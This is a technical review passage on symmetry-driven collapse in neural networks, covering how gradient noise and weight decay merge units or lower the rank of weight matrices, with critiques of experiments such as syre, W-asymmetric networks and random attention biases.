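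Now suppose that only the strong mode is real and the other two come from errors in the labels. The expected squared distance between student and teacher is then

- 0.39 if training stays at the high rate, because the strong mode is too small on average and fluctuates widely;
- 0.095 if training uses only the low rate for long enough to learn all three modes;
- 0.047 if training starts with a long high-rate phase and ends before the weak modes recover.

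Without gradient noise, the distance would be 0.05, and all of it would come from the two false modes. The remaining distance of 0.047 in the third case comes almost entirely from fluctuation in the strong mode. Lowering the learning rate further would remove this fluctuation.

Chen and colleagues ran this schedule on a student with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The teacher had eight modes with strengths from 0.5 to 1, and the training set had 1,024 examples. They trained for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3.0, then 10,000 steps at 0.3, and averaged the results over 256 runs. More gradient noise pushed the learned modes closer to zero before the learning rate dropped and led to lower test error afterward. They then looked for the same pattern in image networks.

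The filter keeps modes that are strong in the training data, whether or not they are real. It works here because label errors limit which teacher modes are detectable. In a large square matrix with errors scaled so that their largest singular value is 2, a teacher mode of strength 2 appears in the data with strength 2.5, but one weaker than 1 produces no singular value above 2. A threshold of 2 would therefore remove every false mode and keep every detectable real one. A threshold set too high would also remove real modes that are weak but detectable.

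This account also predicts no such benefit when every batch contains new data, because there are no fixed errors to memorize. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites consistent evidence from Vyas and colleagues (2024), who found that convolutional networks and transformers trained on fresh data reached the same solution whether they switched from high to low noise or had low noise throughout.

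### Chosen noise and minibatch noise

In the teacher-student model, the noise has the same strength ζ² however well the network fits. Real minibatch noise depends on the remaining error. Corlouer and colleagues calculated it for linear networks with whitened inputs and aligned, balanced weights. In a two-layer network, the relative noise in a mode is proportional to

2(s − ŝ)² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The first term comes from the random choice of inputs and disappears once the student has learned the mode. For weak modes and noisy labels, the second term dominates and the noise is nearly constant, as Chen and colleagues assume.

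If the labels are exact, no learning rate can make an unlearned mode collapse, because each example pushes the mode outward in proportion to sx², where x is the input along that mode, and this is never negative. In Corlouer and colleagues' experiments, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, strongest first, but took longer. Their results also suggest caution about continuous-time models, since in one comparison SGD needed about 200 units of training time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the corresponding stochastic differential equation needed about 30.

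The assumption that noise never mixes modes is just as important. In a 64-by-64 problem, general label noise adds 4,096 random numbers to the gradient of the combined matrix, but the solvable model keeps only the 64 that act along the modes, leaving out the perpendicular noise that pushes weights outward. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with minibatches in place of added label noise, and smaller batches again gave lower test error. This supports the direction of the effect, but the threshold formula does not necessarily apply to minibatch noise.

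The solvable model also starts with its singular vectors aligned to the data. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) instead studies networks that start in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely change during training. Label noise makes the second layer oscillate, which gradually shrinks the weights until the network leaves that regime.

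## Duplicate, vanishing and low-rank units observed in trained networks

No formula gives the noise level at which units in a full-size network should collapse, so the evidence for collapse in these networks comes from inspecting trained weights. Researchers have found units with very small weights, near-duplicate units and low-rank matrices in both image classifiers and transformers. However, most of these networks were trained with weight decay, and several processes unrelated to symmetry produce similar patterns.

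### Counting distinct units in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU might create further invariant sets. For two units in the same layer, with θₐ and θ_b holding their incoming and outgoing weights, they measured the distance

d = 2‖θₐ − θ_b‖² / (‖θₐ‖² + ‖θ_b‖²).

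The measure d is 0 for identical units and about 2 for units that start from independent random weights. A unit counted as vanishing if its norm was below 10% of the largest in its layer. Among the remaining units, those with d below 0.1 counted as identical. Because d is a squared measure, two units of equal norm with d = 0.1 are 32% of their norm apart, at an angle of 18 degrees. Chen and colleagues call this threshold stringent and describe it as a distance of 10% of the units' norms, which overlooks the squaring. Units 32% apart are still far closer than they would be by chance, since random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular.

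In some layers the distances stayed near 2 throughout training. In others a peak formed near 0, and the units fell into large clusters. Units with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the invariant set requires.

After 100,000 steps, networks trained at higher learning rates generally had fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units dropped sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, as expected if the extra channels were redundant. In ResNet-18, the share went up and down from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the skip connections, which put stricter conditions on an invariant set.

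They also tested the schedule that had helped in their teacher-student model. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. They lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps, with eight runs for each. When the drop came later, the network had fewer independent units at that point and reached higher final test accuracy. This matches the prediction, but it does not establish that losing units improved accuracy, because longer training at a high rate changes much else.

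### Weight decay was on in every run

All of these networks were trained with momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, according to the appendix. If the coefficient has its usual meaning in software, γ = 0.00025 and the learning rate also affects how fast weights decay. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective step ten times larger, so a weight that doesn't affect the loss shrinks by a factor of e every 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and every 200,000 steps at 0.001. After 100,000 steps, such a weight would be negligible at the higher rate but still have 61% of its original size at the lower one. A comparison across learning rates at a fixed number of steps could therefore show fewer units at high rates even if gradient noise had no effect.

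Weight decay explains the schedule experiment less easily. A weight that had received no gradient from the loss since the start would already be below 1% of its initial size by the first drop, at 10,000 steps. The units that disappeared between 10,000 and 40,000 steps must therefore have received gradients from the loss that counteracted decay for part of that time.

Label noise gives better evidence for the noise mechanism, because it leaves the speed of weight decay unchanged. Chen and colleagues gave a share of each batch random wrong labels, redrawn each time, and trained for a million steps at a fixed learning rate. Networks trained with more label noise ended up with fewer independent units. But wrong labels also weaken the average gradient toward the right answer, which makes it easier for weight decay to overcome. With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, that gradient is 22% weaker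 for a network that still gives every class equal probability.

Replacing the random labels with their average, 80% for the right class and 2.2% for each of the others, would separate these effects. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient depends linearly on the label, so this change removes the label noise but keeps the average gradient at any given weights the same. If units still merge as often, label noise was not the cause.

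When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size at a learning rate of 0.02, with four runs per setting, they found "complex shifts" in the number of independent units, with no consistent trend. The theory suggests that smaller batches should leave fewer independent units because they add noise. They conjecture that sampling without replacement and the random changes that data augmentation makes to the images caused the discrepancy. Augmentation seems a weak explanation, since noise from independent augmentations also averages out in larger batches.

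Another possibility is that a network trained with larger batches processes each image more times in the same number of steps. In 100,000 steps on 50,000 images, a batch size of 32 gives 64 passes over the data and a batch size of 512 gives 1,024. The network with larger batches can fit the training data more closely, and once little error remains, even weak decay can merge redundant units. This would offset the reduction in gradient noise. Comparing networks at equal training loss, with decay switched off, would test this explanation.

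### ResNet-18 with and without weight decay

Ziyin trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay for 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, then correlated the activations of the 128 units in the penultimate layer over 2,000 test images. The units formed blocks that responded almost identically when the decay coefficient was 0.001, but such blocks were rare without decay. The pattern was similar before and after the activation function.

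Both networks trained on minibatches, so gradient noise alone was evidently not enough to form these blocks at this learning rate and batch size. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of weight decay, because turning off decay can also weaken the noise. Without decay, weights in front of batch normalization grow, which makes each step smaller relative to the weights, and the network can fit its training data more closely.

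Correlated activations are also weaker evidence than matching weights that two units are copies. If one unit's input weights are exactly twice another's, the two are perfectly correlated before the activation function but lie outside the symmetric subspace. The last hidden layer of a classifier also tends to respond in nearly the same way to every image of a given class. With ten classes, there are then few distinct response patterns across 128 units, so many units will correlate whatever their weights. Measuring the distance d in the same networks would show whether the correlated units are copies.

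### Attention matrices

The cleanest evidence for the effect of weight decay alone comes from a very small transformer. Ziyin trained one or two single-head attention layers, with no feed-forward part, to infer a linear rule from 49 examples in the input. Training used Adam on the full batch of 500 sequences, so there was no minibatch noise. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the query and key matrices. The two ranks rose and fell together within each layer, as expected from their joint rotation symmetry, but ranks in different layers did not.

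Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention layers in larger vision and language models trained with weight decay lost significant rank, both in the query-key product and in the product of the value and output projections. The loss also occurred when the model never saw the same data twice, so it does not depend on memorizing a fixed training set. Low rank could make language models worse, and setting the decay strength separately for attention layers had advantages. This fits the nuclear-norm argument, in which decay shrinks useful singular values along with useless ones.

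How much weight decay reduces rank in a modern language model depends strongly on the decay coefficient. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that rank fell steadily as the coefficient increased. The attention matrices were still close to full rank at the default of 0.1, but a coefficient of 1.0 cut the rank of the query-key product roughly in half.

Published counts for pretrained vision transformers are harder to interpret. In their 2025 paper on symmetry breaking and restoration, Ziyin and colleagues report similar "degrees of symmetry" in the attention layers of ViT-Base, with about 80 million parameters, and ViT-Large, with about 300 million. They counted the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is the query matrix, along which the query and key matrices had nearly equal strength. They take the similarity between the two models as a sign that symmetry limits a model's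 complexity regardless of its size.

A direction passes this test whether both matrices have lost it or both are equally strong in it. Weight decay balances the two matrices even when they keep full rank, so a layer that has lost no directions can get the highest score. The singular values of the query-key product would show directly how many directions these models have lost.

### Merging one by one or in blocks

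Deep networks contain nested symmetries. If two groups of units have the same internal structure, one can swap the whole groups as well as the units inside them. Ramachandran and Sra asked whether this lets whole groups merge at once. They treated training as percolation, in which links between separate items join them into large clusters.

One experiment compared two networks built from the same GELU units. The first summed N units in a flat layer, and the second arranged them as the leaves of a binary tree, where swapping any two sibling branches is an exact symmetry. Both learned a function that a single GELU unit can compute, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay coefficient of 0.01 and batches of eight. Two leaves counted as linked when all the parameters on their paths to the root nearly matched. The table gives results over 32 runs per setting.

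| | Tree, N = 16 | Flat, N = 16 | Tree, N = 32 | Flat, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with one cluster | 19% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Average number of clusters at the end | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Largest single jump in cluster size | 4 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| Growth steps that added one unit | 74% | 68% | 65% | 60% |

With 32 units, the tree merged two complete halves three times, which the flat layer never did. Nested symmetry thus allows block mergers, but most growth in both networks still happened one unit at a time. With 16 units, the tree ended with more clusters on average than the flat layer. Higher levels of the tree merged at roughly even intervals, which Ramachandran and Sra attribute to weight decay shrinking the differences between siblings at a steady rate.

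In a smaller test, they trained six GELU units with strong label noise until about two clusters remained, then made the target function more complicated. Clusters split in 30% of the 40 runs, compared with 3% when nothing changed. When they also lowered the learning rate and the label noise, only 12% split within 2,000 steps, partly because the lower rate made any escape twenty times slower. About a third of the pairs already counted as linked at initialization, so this test is weaker evidence about how clusters form than about whether they can split.

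For larger networks, Ramachandran and Sra tracked the effective rank of one weight matrix, a smooth count of how many singular values carry most of the total. They tested whether the variation in this rank between runs rose in bursts, spaced as their theory of successive mergers predicts. Randomized signals with the same frequency content matched the predicted spacing at least as well as the real signal in 4.9% of cases for a network trained on heart-disease records, 10.7% for clothing images and 80.2% for credit records. None of 1,000 randomized signals matched it as well for the small transformer from their AdamW tests, trained on addition modulo 17. Even that result is evidence about the timing of the bursts and does not show that units merged, since a matrix can lose effective rank without any two units becoming alike.

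The transformer gives more direct evidence about the cause, because Ramachandran and Sra measured each force between pairs of its 512 feed-forward units separately. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.5, the total average force pulled the units of a pair together at 63 to 74% of checkpoints. The gradient of the loss alone pushed them apart at 89 to 95%, so the pull came from weight decay. Gradient noise was more than a hundred times weaker than these average forces, even with dropout on.

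This experiment is poorly suited to detecting noise-driven collapse because each batch contained 128 of only 202 training examples, which left little gradient noise. Units still approached each other during some periods, so they can do so with almost no help from noise. In those periods, the squared distance between them typically shrank by a factor of e in 800 to 1,400 steps. Weight decay alone would have taken 333 steps, so the loss slowed the approach. In about 40% of the periods between training instabilities, pairs moved apart instead.

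Few units became true copies. At the end of one run, 344 units had norms above half the median, and 114 of the roughly 59,000 pairs among them were within the chosen distance of each other. Most close pairs elsewhere in the data were units that weight decay was driving to zero together. Two units with negligible weights are always close, so including vanishing units in a count of duplicates exaggerates merging. Chen and colleagues avoided this by removing vanishing units first.

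### Units that never switch on

A frozen ReLU unit, one that is off for every training example, can vanish without any attraction to a symmetric subspace. Only weight decay acts on it, which shrinks its incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights by the same factor at every step. Since w and b shrink together, w·x + b stays negative as long as the unit's inputs do not change much, so the unit stays off as its weights shrink to zero. Its final weights look the same as those of a unit that collapsed because of symmetry.

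Dead ReLU units and units drawn to the symmetric subspace behave differently earlier in training. A dead ReLU unit stops firing while its weights are still large, and the weights then shrink at the rate set by weight decay. A unit drawn to the symmetric subspace can keep responding to inputs while its weights shrink, at a rate that depends on the data. Recording each unit's activity and weight norm during training would therefore distinguish the two. Turning off weight decay would too, because a dead unit would then keep its large weights.

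This explanation applies much less to the networks of Chen and colleagues, because GELU is not exactly flat over any range of inputs. At an input of −5 its slope is only about −0.000007, so weight decay can easily outweigh the gradient there. But as the weights shrink, the input moves toward zero, where the slope is ½, and the unit starts to receive substantial gradients again. The unit can therefore vanish only if its weights decay to zero while it is still receiving these gradients.

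### Gradients with few directions

Weight decay can also lower rank by gradually erasing everything except recent gradients. Chen and colleagues cite Galanti and colleagues for extending the link between decay and low rank from linear networks to deep ones trained with SGD. The basic argument concerns a single weight matrix W. With a = 2ηγ, unrolling k steps of SGD gives

W(t) = (1 − a)ᵏ W(t − k) − η Σⱼ (1 − a)ʲ G(t − 1 − j),

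where j runs from 0 to k − 1 and G is the minibatch gradient of the training loss. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a matrix of rank one to G, so the sum has rank at most kB. After about 4.6/a steps the old weights contribute only 1% of their original size. If the norm of W is steady, W is then within about 1% of a matrix with rank at most 4.6B/a.

This limit is far too loose to explain the image networks. For a learning rate of 0.1, γ = 0.00025 and a batch size of 128, it is nearly 12 million, whereas the widest layers of these networks have at most a few thousand units. Momentum lowers it only about tenfold. The limit matters only when batches are tiny and weight decay is strong. For example, it falls to 460 with a batch size of one and γ = 0.05. The limit also predicts that the permitted rank grows in proportion to the batch size, which is easy to test. It cannot explain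 why Ziyin's small transformer lost rank under full-batch training.

The limit becomes more relevant if gradients from many batches share the same few directions. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens in transformers, and that AdamW's decay then erases the other directions. When they trained an eight-layer model with two billion parameters on Wikipedia text, the stable rank of the attention and feed-forward output projection matrices fell sharply.

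Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It can fall because one singular value grows. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of about 2, although its rank is 100. A feed-forward matrix can also have low rank without duplicate units, since the output weights of hundreds of distinct units can span only a few directions.

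To separate this cause from symmetry in attention, one could replace the query and key matrices with a single trained matrix and keep the decay the same. If rank falls because the gradients have few directions, the single matrix should still lose rank. If rank falls because two matrices are multiplied, decay should shrink the single matrix without removing directions that carry a signal.

### Small initial weights

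A network may be near a symmetric subspace because it started there and has not left yet. Under gradient flow, two equal weights whose product should learn a mode of strength s grow as eˢᵗ while they are small, so from an initial size of 0.001 they take about 6.9/s to become large. A mode of strength 1 appears at about time 7 and a mode of strength 0.1 at about time 69. Between those times, a network learning both modes has nearly rank one, even without gradient noise or weight decay.

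Ziyin and colleagues observed the nonlinear version in a five-layer tanh network with 64 units per layer, trained from near-zero weights by gradient descent without weight decay. Neighbouring units in the first layer began almost identical, with distances of order 10⁻⁴, and separated at about the times when the loss dropped quickly. If training stopped before the last separation, the network would still contain duplicates, but they would be left over from the start of training rather than pulled together by it.

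The full history of the weights distinguishes the two cases, because attraction brings together units that were once far apart. The peak that Chen and colleagues saw forming near d = 0 suggests attraction, but d measures the difference between two units relative to their size. If two units start 0.01 apart and grow in parallel until both have norm 1, d falls to 0.0001 although they are no closer than before. Attraction requires the unnormalized difference ‖θₐ − θ_b‖ to shrink. Ramachandran and Sra tracked this quantity in their transformer and found that it shrank during many periods.

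### Tasks that need few units

The number of units a network keeps also depends on how many the task requires. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with 64 units per layer to imitate randomly generated teacher networks, using Adam with a weight decay coefficient of 0.01. The trained networks had more near-duplicate units when the teacher had fewer units, the labels were noisier, or the inputs were weaker. A small transformer gave similar results. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers had lower rank and more near-duplicate units than the early ones.

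A simple task makes units redundant but not necessarily identical. Under gradient descent without decay, redundant units with sufficiently large random initial weights can fit the data and stay different. To find out what merges them, an experiment would need to keep the task, the initial weights and the final training loss fixed, and vary decay and gradient noise separately. None of the experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 did this. Their unit counts are consistent with attraction by noise but more strongly support a role for weight decay.

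## Experiments that remove or add a symmetry

To test whether a symmetry causes units to merge, researchers can remove the symmetry, keep the rest of training the same and check whether the units still merge. This is more direct than inspecting trained networks, which cannot show why their units merged. But it is hard to change only the symmetry, because the known ways of removing a parameter symmetry also change the penalty, the architecture or the size of some weights.

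### A penalty centred on a random point

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, proposed a method called syre, short for "symmetry removal", which works without knowing what symmetries a network has. Before training, it draws a random offset θ₀, with standard deviation σ₀ in each coordinate, and keeps it fixed. The loss becomes

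ℓ(θ + θ₀; x) + γ‖θ‖².

The network computes with φ = θ + θ₀, but the decay acts only on θ. In terms of φ, the loss is

ℓ(φ; x) + γ‖φ − θ₀‖².

Syre is therefore ordinary training with a weight decay that pulls the parameters toward a random point θ₀ instead of zero. The data term keeps its symmetries, but a reflection leaves the penalty unchanged only if θ₀ lies in that reflection's symmetric subspace. If there are countably many such subspaces, a random point has probability zero of lying in any of them. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the new loss then has no reflection symmetry for any σ₀ above zero. The theorem excludes a few degenerate losses, such as linear functions.

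Rotations need an extra step because they contain infinitely many reflections. If a loss depends only on the length of a two-dimensional weight vector, every line through the origin is a symmetric subspace, and one of these lines passes through θ₀. To remove the symmetries that remain, Ziyin and colleagues give each weight a slightly different decay, γDᵢθᵢ², with each Dᵢ drawn from a narrow range around 1. This leaves at most finitely many reflections, and none under a further assumption.

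The experiments set every Dᵢ to 1. This should be enough to remove the reflection symmetries of attention, because a reflection symmetry along n remains only if the offsets of the query and key matrices satisfy U₀n = 0 and V₀n = 0. No direction n satisfies both equations when the offsets are random matrices with at least as many rows as columns.

The offset breaks the symmetry only weakly. On the symmetric subspace, the data term has no transverse gradient, so only the decay pushes the parameters off the subspace. This push has size 2γ‖Pθ₀‖, which is of order γσ₀√k for k transverse directions. (The theorem on general groups states a factor of k, but its proof gives √k.) Ziyin and colleagues recommend a σ₀ of 0.01/√d for a layer of width d, about 1% of the usual initial weights. With d = 512 and γ = 0.00025, the push on each weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

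Whether so small a push matters depends on the loss. Under gradient flow, a displacement z in a transverse direction with curvature h follows

dz/dt = −(h + 2γ)z + 2γz₀,

where z₀ is the offset in that direction. If h + 2γ is negative, the displacement grows exponentially and the unit escapes. If it is positive, the displacement settles at 2γz₀/(h + 2γ). For a redundant unit, with h = 0, this is z₀ itself, so the unit stays near the symmetric subspace but not on it.

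Ziyin and colleagues tested the escape on a two-layer ReLU network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They started some hidden units as exact copies. Under ordinary training with SGD or Adam, the network stayed trapped, and the final loss was higher when more units had started as copies. With syre, the number of copies did not affect the final solution.

In ordinary training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, by contrast, syre changed test accuracy very little as long as σ₀ was below 0.2/√d. Either symmetric solutions do little harm in this setting, or the offset is too weak to prevent the harm.

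### Self-supervised features

The most detailed test of syre on a collapsed representation uses SimCLR, which trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar outputs to two altered copies of the same image and different outputs to different images. The SimCLR loss depends only on inner products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs leaves it unchanged. The last weight matrix W can then lose any output direction n, meaning that nᵀW = 0. Researchers call the resulting low-rank output "dimensional collapse", and they usually discard the last layers after training because features from earlier layers work better.

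Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a two-layer projection head on CIFAR-100, then trained linear classifiers on the features before and after the head. The table gives σ₀ in units of 1/√d. Eigenvalues of the features below 10⁻⁵ count as near zero.

| Training | Eigenvalues near zero | Accuracy before the head | Accuracy after the head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 46.8% | 22.2% | 24.6 |
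| syre in the head, σ₀ = 0.1 | 0% | 46.8% | 31.7% | 15.1 |
| syre in the head, σ₀ = 0.01 | 0% | 46.2% | 32.5% | 13.7 |
| syre in all layers, σ₀ = 0.1 | 0% | 44.6% | 30.7% | 13.9 |
| syre in all layers, σ₀ = 0.01 | 0% | 45.4% | 32.4% | 13.0 |

They conclude that symmetry explains about 50% of the gap. The best accuracy after the head, 32.5%, recovers 10.3 of the original 24.6 points, or 42%. The gap shrinks by 47% in the last row, but partly because accuracy before the head also fell.

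Even 42% may overstate the effect of symmetry on training. If weight decay pulls W toward a random matrix W₀ instead of zero, the directions that training doesn't use still carry a faint random mixture of the earlier features. A linear classifier can amplify a faint signal, which would also explain why a tenfold change in σ₀ hardly affected accuracy. To test this, one could train the head normally, add the random offset afterwards and then fit the classifier. If accuracy again rose to about 32%, the gain would come from the random matrix rather than better training.

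### Posterior collapse and small classifiers

In a variational autoencoder, an encoder maps each image to a distribution over latent variables, and a decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution. A penalty of strength β pulls the distributions toward a fixed prior. In posterior collapse, the distributions of some or all latent variables match the prior for every image, so those variables carry no information about the image.

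Ziyin and colleagues trained such a model, with 200 latent variables, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Posterior collapse appeared at a β of 5 or 10 (the paper gives both values). Using syre in the encoder raised the rank of its output and lowered the reconstruction error.

But reconstruction error is only part of the objective. When β is large, the penalty for using a latent variable can outweigh the improvement in reconstruction, and the best solution is then to ignore the image. In that case syre changes which solution is best rather than helping the model escape a worse one. The example reconstructions also used γ = 1,000, which may have kept the encoder close to its random offset. The decoder would then have learned to reconstruct images from a nearly random compression of them.

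The experiment also does not identify the symmetry responsible, because syre removes every reflection symmetry at once. Ziyin had attributed posterior collapse to the symmetry under joint rotation of the encoder's last matrix and the decoder's first, whereas the syre paper attributes the result to removing the encoder's permutation symmetry.

Ziyin and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 300 units per layer to classify MNIST digits. They either raised the weight decay or weakened the signal by multiplying the inputs by a small factor. With ordinary weight decay, the first layer's output lost rank and accuracy fell sharply, while syre kept both rank and accuracy higher. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

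The proofs on weight decay predict collapse to zero when decay is strong and signals are weak. Accuracy may not reveal this collapse, because it depends only on which output is largest, and a network whose outputs have nearly vanished can still classify images correctly. The training loss would better show how much syre had restored.

### What syre changes besides the symmetry

Without weight decay (γ = 0), syre leaves the loss unchanged and only shifts the weights' starting point slightly. The experiments therefore test whether collapse depends on the penalty having its minimum in the symmetric subspace. They provide much less evidence about gradient noise. When noise makes the subspace attractive, the push from syre stops the weights from converging to it exactly, but the weights can still stay close to it most of the time.

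Moving the centre of the penalty also raises the measured rank for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Under syre, the weights of a dead ReLU unit decay to their offsets instead of to zero, and any direction of a weight matrix that receives no gradient keeps its random values. Ziyin and colleagues report that syre shifts the eigenvalues of the representation by an amount proportional to σ₀. They count rank with fixed cutoffs between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, so a small shift can turn a low-rank result into a full-rank one.

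In a network trained to imitate a random teacher, replacing up to 80% of the labels with wrong ones lowered the rank under ordinary decay but not under syre. This result may not support the noise mechanism, because if the offset keeps the eigenvalues above the cutoff, the rank under syre would stay constant however strongly label noise pushed the network toward collapse.

A better control would change the penalty but keep the symmetry. In a network with one hidden layer, every unit could receive the same random offset. The penalty would then pull toward a nonzero point, as in syre, but exchanging two units would still leave it unchanged. If units merged with a shared offset and stayed apart with separate ones, the exchange symmetry would be causing the merging, not the nonzero centre. A run without weight decay would show how much of the benefit comes from just removing the pull toward zero.

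Theory can also separate the effect of symmetry from that of the penalty. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) calculated which functions a network favours in the long run under Langevin dynamics, which adds noise of equal strength to every weight. They let the regularization strength go to zero and found that, in linear networks, the remaining entropy terms still favoured low-rank functions. Symmetry can therefore favour low rank even as the penalty vanishes, but the mechanism differs from that of SGD because Langevin noise does not vanish on a symmetric subspace.

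### Fixing some of the weights

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) removed permutation symmetry by changing the architecture. Their W-asymmetric networks fix some of each unit's input weights at random constants, with a different pattern of fixed weights for each unit, so exchanging two units changes the function. The constants need to be much larger than typical trained weights, with a standard deviation of about 1 against 0.03 in one example. A second design mixes the units inside the activation function, but it was less effective at removing the effects of symmetry.

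Lim and colleagues mainly tested whether two separately trained networks could be averaged, and did not measure rank or count duplicate units. For ordinary ResNets with eight times the usual width, the averaged network's test loss was 2.64 higher than the mean test loss of the two original networks. For W-asymmetric ones, it was only 0.03 higher.

A 16-layer Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over each weight, reached only 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The W-asymmetric version, whose large fixed weights break the symmetry, reached 55.2%. The ordinary network may have collapsed into a symmetric subspace, but the comparison does not show this, because large fixed weights also help signals pass through many layers.

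Ziyin and colleagues compared syre with this approach on a linear regression whose 200 coefficients are products uᵢwᵢ. Syre prevented collapse, but fixing 30% of the weights did not. If the fixed weights were chosen independently in the two layers, however, both weights remained free in 49% of the pairs, and those pairs kept their rescaling symmetry. The fixed values were also small (a scale of 0.01), contrary to what Lim and colleagues recommend. Lim and colleagues had proved only that the method removes permutation symmetries, and this test shows that it can leave others in place.

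Another comparison shows that removing symmetry can worsen the solution. Ziyin and colleagues minimized (wᵀw)² − wᵀBw, where w has 1,000 entries and B is a random symmetric matrix. The minimum lies along the top eigenvector of B, so w has no component along the other 999 eigenvectors, and reflections that flip those directions leave it unchanged. Less symmetric solutions have a higher objective value. Syre allowed a smooth tradeoff between symmetry and the objective, whereas dropout, ordinary weight decay and fixed weights did not.

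Formally breaking a symmetry may also have little effect in practice. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, treat syre and W-asymmetric networks as versions of the same scheme, which replaces each trained matrix W with F + D⊙W, where F and D are fixed. They ask how much extra weight norm one unit needs to take over another's role on the inputs the network actually receives. For instance, a unit with no connection to a certain pixel may recover the same information from neighbouring pixels with little extra norm. When the data vary in only a few directions, many units in a wide layer remain nearly interchangeable.

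Large fixed weights make such exchanges more disruptive, and Bürgin and colleagues note that both methods rely on large fixed weights to make networks mergeable without first matching up their units. But when the fixed part dominates, the network behaves much like one with random features and cannot learn certain functions. Weaker symmetry breaking may leave near-symmetries in place.

### Random biases in attention

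Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, broke the rotation symmetries of attention by adding random, untrained biases to the queries and values. They drew new biases for each batch, because a single fixed bias leaves the symmetry under rotations around it intact. They trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on 500 million tokens. The table gives the best validation loss from two runs.

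| Optimizer | Symmetric attention | With random biases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | 3.93 | 3.35 | −0.58 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | −0.16 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | +0.15 |

The three optimizers that improved respect rotations at least approximately, while AdamW does not. This fits the idea that the rotation symmetry had limited their performance, though the sample is small and the gain depended on the rest of the network. Most runs used an activation function with trainable slopes. With the more common GELU, the average gain for Energy Conserving Descent, a frictionless physics-based method, fell from 0.49 to 0.03.

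Silverstein and colleagues attribute the gains to conserved quantities rather than collapse. In their account, a rotation symmetry conserves a kind of angular momentum, which diverts motion away from directions that reduce the loss. The biases also give the model a new way to favour certain tokens regardless of the query, which could reduce the loss by itself.

The same intervention could test for lost rank. If the query and key matrices have both lost a direction n, a query bias with a component along n gives the key matrix a gradient in that direction, so the matrices are no longer trapped at the lower rank. Silverstein and colleagues did not report the ranks of these matrices, which would show whether the biases had this effect.

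### Adding a symmetry to make weights sparse

The reverse experiment is to add a symmetry to a model and check whether the predicted structure appears. Spred, a method Ziyin and Wang introduced in 2023, replaces each weight with a product uw and applies ordinary weight decay to both factors, which amounts to an L1 penalty on the product.

Ziyin generalized this to a method called DCS, for "differentiable constraint by symmetry", which is meant to push any chosen projection Pθ toward zero. It trains three vectors w, u and v and uses

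θ = (I − P)v + (Pw)⊙(Pu),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, with decay on w and u. As printed, this formula works only if P selects individual coordinates. To merge two weights, P must project onto the direction (1, −1). Both Pw and Pu are then multiples of (1, −1), and their entrywise product is a multiple of (1, 1), so the two weights are always equal and the model cannot choose to separate them. Multiplying the coordinates of w and u in a basis for the image of P would fix this.

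Spred is unaffected because its P is the identity. Ziyin applied it to every weight of a ResNet-18 and trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a decay coefficient of 0.0005. The ordinary and factored networks both reached about 93% test accuracy, but the factored one was very sparse. Setting all its weights below 10⁻⁶ to zero made no noticeable difference.

This intervention is cleaner than syre in that both networks can compute the same functions and used the same decay coefficient, so the change of parametrization must have caused the sparsity. An L1 penalty on ordinary weights has the same minima, however, so the result does not show that sparsity requires a symmetry. Zhao and colleagues treat adding or removing symmetries as a design choice, since each has benefits.

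### Neural collapse

Late in the training of a classifier, a pattern called neural collapse appears. The last-layer features of all images in a class converge to nearly the same point, and these points spread out so that every pair of classes forms the same angle. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees and the points span nine dimensions. Ziyin attributes neural collapse to permutation symmetry, citing the blocks of correlated units in a ResNet-18 trained with weight decay.

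Merged units would lower the rank of the features, but they don't explain why the rank should be nine or why the angles should be equal. Neural collapse doesn't require merged units either, since distinct units can also produce low-rank features.

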